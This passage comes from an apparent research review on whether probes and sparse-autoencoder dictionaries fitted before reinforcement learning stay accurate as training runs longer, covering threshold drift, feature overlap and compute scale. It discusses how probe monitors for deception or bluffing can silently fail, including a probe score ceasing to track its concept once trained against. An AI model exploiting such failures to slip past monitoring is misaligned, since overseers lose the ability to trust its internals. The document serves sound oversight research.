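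This procedure prevents changes in the weights from affecting the probe, but it requires running a second model. With it, an auditor could keep using an old probe after training. However, the base model's activations reflect only the text, so the probe can't detect a belief or plan that is present in the trained model's activations but doesn't show in its writing.

The procedure also doesn't ensure that the probe stays accurate when the text changes. *Drop the Act* reports how many steps scored above 0.9 on this same probe. A fall in that number could mean the reasoning had become less performative, or that reinforcement learning had produced a style of writing that the probe scores incorrectly. Separating these explanations would require a measure that doesn't depend on the probe.

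*Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when RLVR teaches a model to bluff, keeps the problems the same and changes the weights. The researchers fitted a linear probe to tell whether the answer to a problem could be derived, with a positive score meaning yes. They then tested the unchanged probe on held-out problems in models trained from the same starting point. The probe was 99% accurate on one starting model.

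In ten runs from that model that the paper counts as collapsed, the probe's average score was between +22 and +27 on problems with a derivable answer and between +2 and +13 on the others. The two groups were still well apart, but both averages were now positive, so the old threshold would classify many underivable problems as derivable. In six collapsed runs from another starting model, on which the probe had been 90% accurate, the frozen probe's AUROC was still 0.90 to 0.95. An auditor who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem with the threshold.

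## Do the tools still work as reinforcement learning runs longer?

Two studies from 2026 followed the internal features of small Qwen models through reinforcement learning. Most features stayed in use, and in one study most of the change came within the first 50 steps. But these runs lasted only 250 to 600 steps and covered only mathematics and code, while developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning. A longer run might change little after the first few hundred steps, or it might keep moving the directions that old probes and steering vectors depend on.

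### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics for 600 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, for a total of 13 including the starting model. They rewarded an answer only if it was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags.

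They compared the checkpoints with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a learned dictionary of feature directions. Separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so the same number would refer to different features at different checkpoints. To avoid this, they pooled the activations from all 13 checkpoints at each layer they studied and trained a single SAE on them, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. The main SAE has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

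A feature's drift is its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average at the first. Du, Tang and colleagues measured it at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The largest drift of any feature grew with depth:

| Layer (of 28) | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The absolute values are hard to interpret because another table in the paper evidently uses a different scale, listing drifts of up to 0.81 for single features. The rise towards the output agrees with Cai and colleagues, whose added vectors also disturbed activations most in the last layers. This pattern suggests that a probe in an early or middle layer is safer than one near the output.

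About ten features accounted for most of the change at layer 27. The features that strengthened respond to arithmetic operators, the marks around mathematical formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Those that weakened respond to connecting phrases and to the people, objects and units in a problem.

These drifts can be turned into a prediction for a probe. If a probe has weights w, its average score moves by about

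s · Σ Δ_f (w·d_f)

where Δ_f is the drift of feature f, d_f is the feature's direction, and s is the scale by which the researchers divided the activations. A probe at right angles to the ten or so features that moved would keep nearly the same average score, while a probe for step-by-step formatting would need a new threshold.

The prediction covers only the part of the activation that the SAE can reconstruct. The SAE left 52% of the variance unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end, so a concept's representation could change in the unexplained part without being detected. Averaging can also hide changes that cancel out. If a feature rises by 1 on half the prompts and falls by 1 on the rest, its average drift is zero, but a probe that depends on it would rank the prompts differently.

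### Most of the change came early

About 86% of the total feature amplification had happened by step 50, the first checkpoint after the start. Formatting features changed first, and reasoning-related features later.

Du, Tang and colleagues found that accuracy also levelled off early, and they attribute this to the learning rate, which fell along a cosine curve during the run. That can't fully explain why the features changed so early, because if the curve spanned all 600 steps, the first 50 accounted for only about 17% of the summed learning rate. The model seems to have learned the rewarded format quickly and then had less left to change.

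To test the plateau, the researchers restarted training from it and ran another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. They measured both strict accuracy, which requires the right answer inside the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the wrapper.

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| After 2,000 more steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

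The "before" row is close to the untrained model's scores in the paper's other tests, so the gains probably cover both runs. Most of the improvement in strict accuracy came from the wrapper. Only the gain in lenient accuracy, about 11 percentage points, reflects better reasoning. If the test had 120 problems, as the percentages suggest, that gain is about 1.8 standard errors and could still be partly luck.

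The researchers report only accuracy for the longer run, which shows that the model kept learning after the plateau but not whether its features kept drifting.

The smaller reasoning gain may matter more for steering than its size suggests. When Du, Tang and colleagues added the directions of the amplified features to the starting model, it used the wrapper in 60% of its answers, compared with 53% for the trained model. But adding the directions of a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic didn't reproduce the gain, and holding those features at a set level recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point improvement. These features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the starting model. If longer training brings more changes of this second kind, the success of constant vectors after short runs is weaker evidence that they will work after long ones.

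### Why a pooled dictionary is not a frozen tool

Fixed-SAE Track built its dictionary from all 13 checkpoints, including the last, so the dictionary already reflected the changes from training. An auditor's probe would not, because it is built from the starting model alone.

The nearly constant share of unexplained variance in this study is not evidence that a tool fitted before training would have kept working. Suppose training rotates a concept's direction by 60°. A pooled dictionary can contain one feature for the old direction and another for the new one, so it can rebuild the activations equally well throughout training as the first feature fades and the second grows. A dictionary fitted only on the starting model has just the old direction, along which the concept now has half its former strength (cos 60° = 0.5).

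The pooled dictionary is the right choice for studying what changes during training, which was the researchers' aim. Testing whether an old tool still works requires a dictionary that stays fixed once training begins.

### A dictionary fitted before training

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, ran such a test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They fitted an SAE to the starting model's activations on web text, at layer 21 of 28, and froze it. After reinforcement learning, they fed the same mathematics and code answers to the starting model and the new one, then passed both sets of activations through the frozen SAE.

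This comes close to testing thousands of frozen probes at once, because an SAE computes each feature's strength as a linear probe does, from a weighted sum of the activation plus an offset. Unlike with probes, nobody labelled the concepts in advance.

Zhao and colleagues report the reconstruction cosine, which compares each activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, and the overlap, which is the share of the starting model's 1,000 most frequently active features that were still in the top 1,000 after training. GSPO is similar to GRPO, but it limits how much the probability of a whole answer can change instead of the probability of each token.

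| Task | Model | Reconstruction cosine | Top 1,000 features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Starting model | 0.957 | – |
| Mathematics | After GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Mathematics | After GSPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | Starting model | 0.952 | – |
| Code | After GRPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code | After GSPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

The drop in the cosine is small, but near 1 even a small drop can mean a large relative increase in the part of the activation at right angles to its reconstruction. If every token had the average cosine, that part would have grown from 8.4% of the activation's squared length to 13.1% after GRPO on mathematics, an increase of more than half. On code it would have grown from 9.4% to 10.7%. The old dictionary still describes most of the activation, though noticeably less of it on mathematics.

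The high overlap doesn't mean that each feature still detects the same thing. A feature that was active on 5% of tokens before training and on a completely different 5% afterwards would stay in the top 1,000. Comparing the two models token by token would settle this, and would need no new data because both models processed the same text.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, the researchers tested only the smallest of their three models, whose SAE was also the most accurate. On the starting models' mathematics answers, the average cosine was 0.96 for this model but 0.80 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.85 for OLMo 3 7B. Second, SAEPO uses the SAE's features during training to decide how much credit each token of an answer receives. Zhao and colleagues give no before-and-after figures for ordinary GRPO, so the effect of involving the SAE in training is unknown. *Alignment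 via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a frozen probe's score can stop indicating the concept when that score is part of the training signal, even though a refitted probe may still decode the concept.

### Two overlap figures on different scales

Fixed-SAE Track also reports that the overlap between the features active in the starting model and those active in the current one fell steadily from 1 to 0.716 over the 600 steps. This looks like far more damage than the 94.3% to 97.1% figures, partly because the measures are calculated differently.

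The 0.716 is a Jaccard index, the measure Chan and colleagues used for shared neighbours, and it is always lower than the share of features kept. An index of 0.716 means that about 83% of the starting features remain, so the paper's description of it as a 28% turnover overstates the change. Keeping 94.3% to 97.1% of the top 1,000 features corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.89 to 0.94.

The remaining difference has too many possible causes to interpret:

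| | Fixed-SAE Track | SAEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary fitted on | All 13 checkpoints | The starting model |
| Features compared | Those active on an example | The 1,000 most often active across a body of text |
| Text position | Last token of the prompt | Tokens of written answers |
| Layer | 27 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Active features per token | 32 of 12,288 | About 8 of 65,536 |
| Length of training | 600 steps | 250 steps |

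The choice of layer alone could matter a lot. In Fixed-SAE Track, the largest drift at layer 20 was less than a third of the largest drift at layer 27. A list of frequent features is also more stable than the set active on one example, because a feature can drop out of that set when another grows stronger and displaces it from the top 32.

### Why drift might keep growing

Some of the longest runs in earlier comparisons showed the largest changes. The long ProRL run mixed the activation coordinates more than shorter runs did. A frozen probe lost 15 points of accuracy over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Nguyen and colleagues' extended run on hard problems also began to leave the lazy regime.

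The restraint on the model's outputs may also not last. SAEPO's runs had a KL penalty that compared the model with a fixed copy of the starting model, while Open-Reasoner-Zero had no such penalty. If a developer periodically replaces the fixed copy with the current model, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each stretch of training but not how far it moves in total.

How far a direction moves also depends on what the reward measures. In Fixed-SAE Track, the reward required a particular answer format, and formatting features moved most. The reward didn't depend on honesty or refusal, so there was little reason to expect those directions to move. A reward based on human preferences, or on an agent's conduct during a task, could affect them directly. A plateau in a mathematics run is therefore weak evidence that they would also plateau under such rewards.

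Longer training can also change the text a probe is applied to. In one heavily trained mathematics run, Du, Tang and colleagues saw responses to the training problems shrink from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only the tagged answer. It still wrote solutions of normal length on other tests. A probe that averaged its score over the written reasoning would have had almost no text to use on the training problems.

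How much this would harm a probe depends on how changes in the concept's direction accumulate. Suppose the direction turns by 3° in the first 600 steps and training continues to step 6,000. If later updates mostly cancel, the angle grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches about 9.5°. If they all push the same way, it grows in proportion to the number of steps and reaches 30°.

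| After the first 600 steps | Angle at step 6,000 | Class gap a frozen probe keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No further movement | 3° | 99.9% |
| Random movement | 9.5° | 98.6% |
| Steady movement | 30° | 86.6% |

Only steady movement would do much damage through rotation. A shift that spoils the threshold is a more immediate concern.

### Why it might level off

The early burst in Fixed-SAE Track is the most direct evidence for a plateau. In OLMo 3, the direction for evaluation awareness also barely turned during reinforcement learning. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of unchanged weights fell early and then settled at around 80%.

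One reason to expect this plateau with GRPO is that, as the model masters a fixed set of problems, more groups of sampled answers are entirely correct and so contribute no reward signal. Developers can restore the signal by adding harder problems, as happened in the last 100 steps of Open-Reasoner-Zero, so this kind of plateau lasts only as long as the problem set stays the same.

A model may also need few new features if reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely. Du, Tang and colleagues took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, and sampled 64 answers to each from the model as it was before training. On average, 23.5% of its attempts were correct, and it solved all 29 problems at least once in 64 attempts. These problems are easy, and a model trained for longer on harder ones might have to learn something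 it lacked at the start.

A plateau seems more likely than not for probes unrelated to the reward, such as a harmfulness probe during training on mathematics. But the evidence from mathematics runs gives little reason to expect one for concepts related to the reward.

### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

In 2025, reinforcement learning was usually a small part of training. *How far can reasoning models scale*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage used about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The share was under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both had first learned from other models' reasoning traces, which may be why they needed so little reinforcement learning.

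OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which was released four months earlier. Epoch AI concludes that this figure almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage of training. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest total training runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year.

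Later reports suggest that reinforcement learning's share of training compute did rise sharply, though none measures it across the industry. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning compute. If so, the same base model went through successively larger amounts of reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), from Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports second-hand that the coding company Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model.

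Scale AI, which supplies training data to large developers, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This figure is a share of one supplier's work, not of compute. Epoch AI describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*.

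More reinforcement learning isn't always the best use of a training budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models with different splits between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. In larger models, more reinforcement learning hardly raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, and extra pretraining could raise it more.

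The cost also limits who can run the tests. In a talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert (2026) compared the resources needed for complete frontier post-training with those needed for pretraining at the start of 2023, and said that post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible. Academic groups can fit probes to published checkpoints, but the developers hold the intermediate checkpoints from the largest runs. Developers do build probes for their own large models, as the Gemini probes described earlier show. However, Kramár and colleagues fitted and tested those probes on the same version of the model, so their results don't show how long a probe keeps working as training continues.

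### How far the tested runs fall short

SAEPO's test covered 64,000 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each limited to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most about 520 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion, nearly 4,000 times as many. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the rule of thumb Epoch AI applied to Phi-4-reasoning, SAEPO's run used at most about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. R1's reasoning stage used over 100,000 times as much in early 2025. The largest total training runs had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by then, and a reinforcement learning stage of that size would be about 20 million times larger than SAEPO's.

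Comparing training runs by compute overstates the gap that matters for a probe, because much of the difference in compute comes from larger models, longer answers and bigger batches. How far the weights can move depends on the number of updates and the learning rate. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, about 17 times as many as the main Fixed-SAE Track run and 42 times as many as SAEPO's. But SAEPO's learning rate of 10⁻⁵ was ten times the rate in many of the GRPO runs described earlier. Even with one update per step, SAEPO's weights could have moved as far in 250 steps as the weights in those GRPO runs could in 2,500.

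The limited range of tasks is harder to compensate for. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz about training in which models act inside simulated environments, such as copies of banking websites, and learn from whether they reach their goals. Neither Fixed-SAE Track nor SAEPO trained a model this way or tested a labelled probe for deception, refusal or harmful intent.
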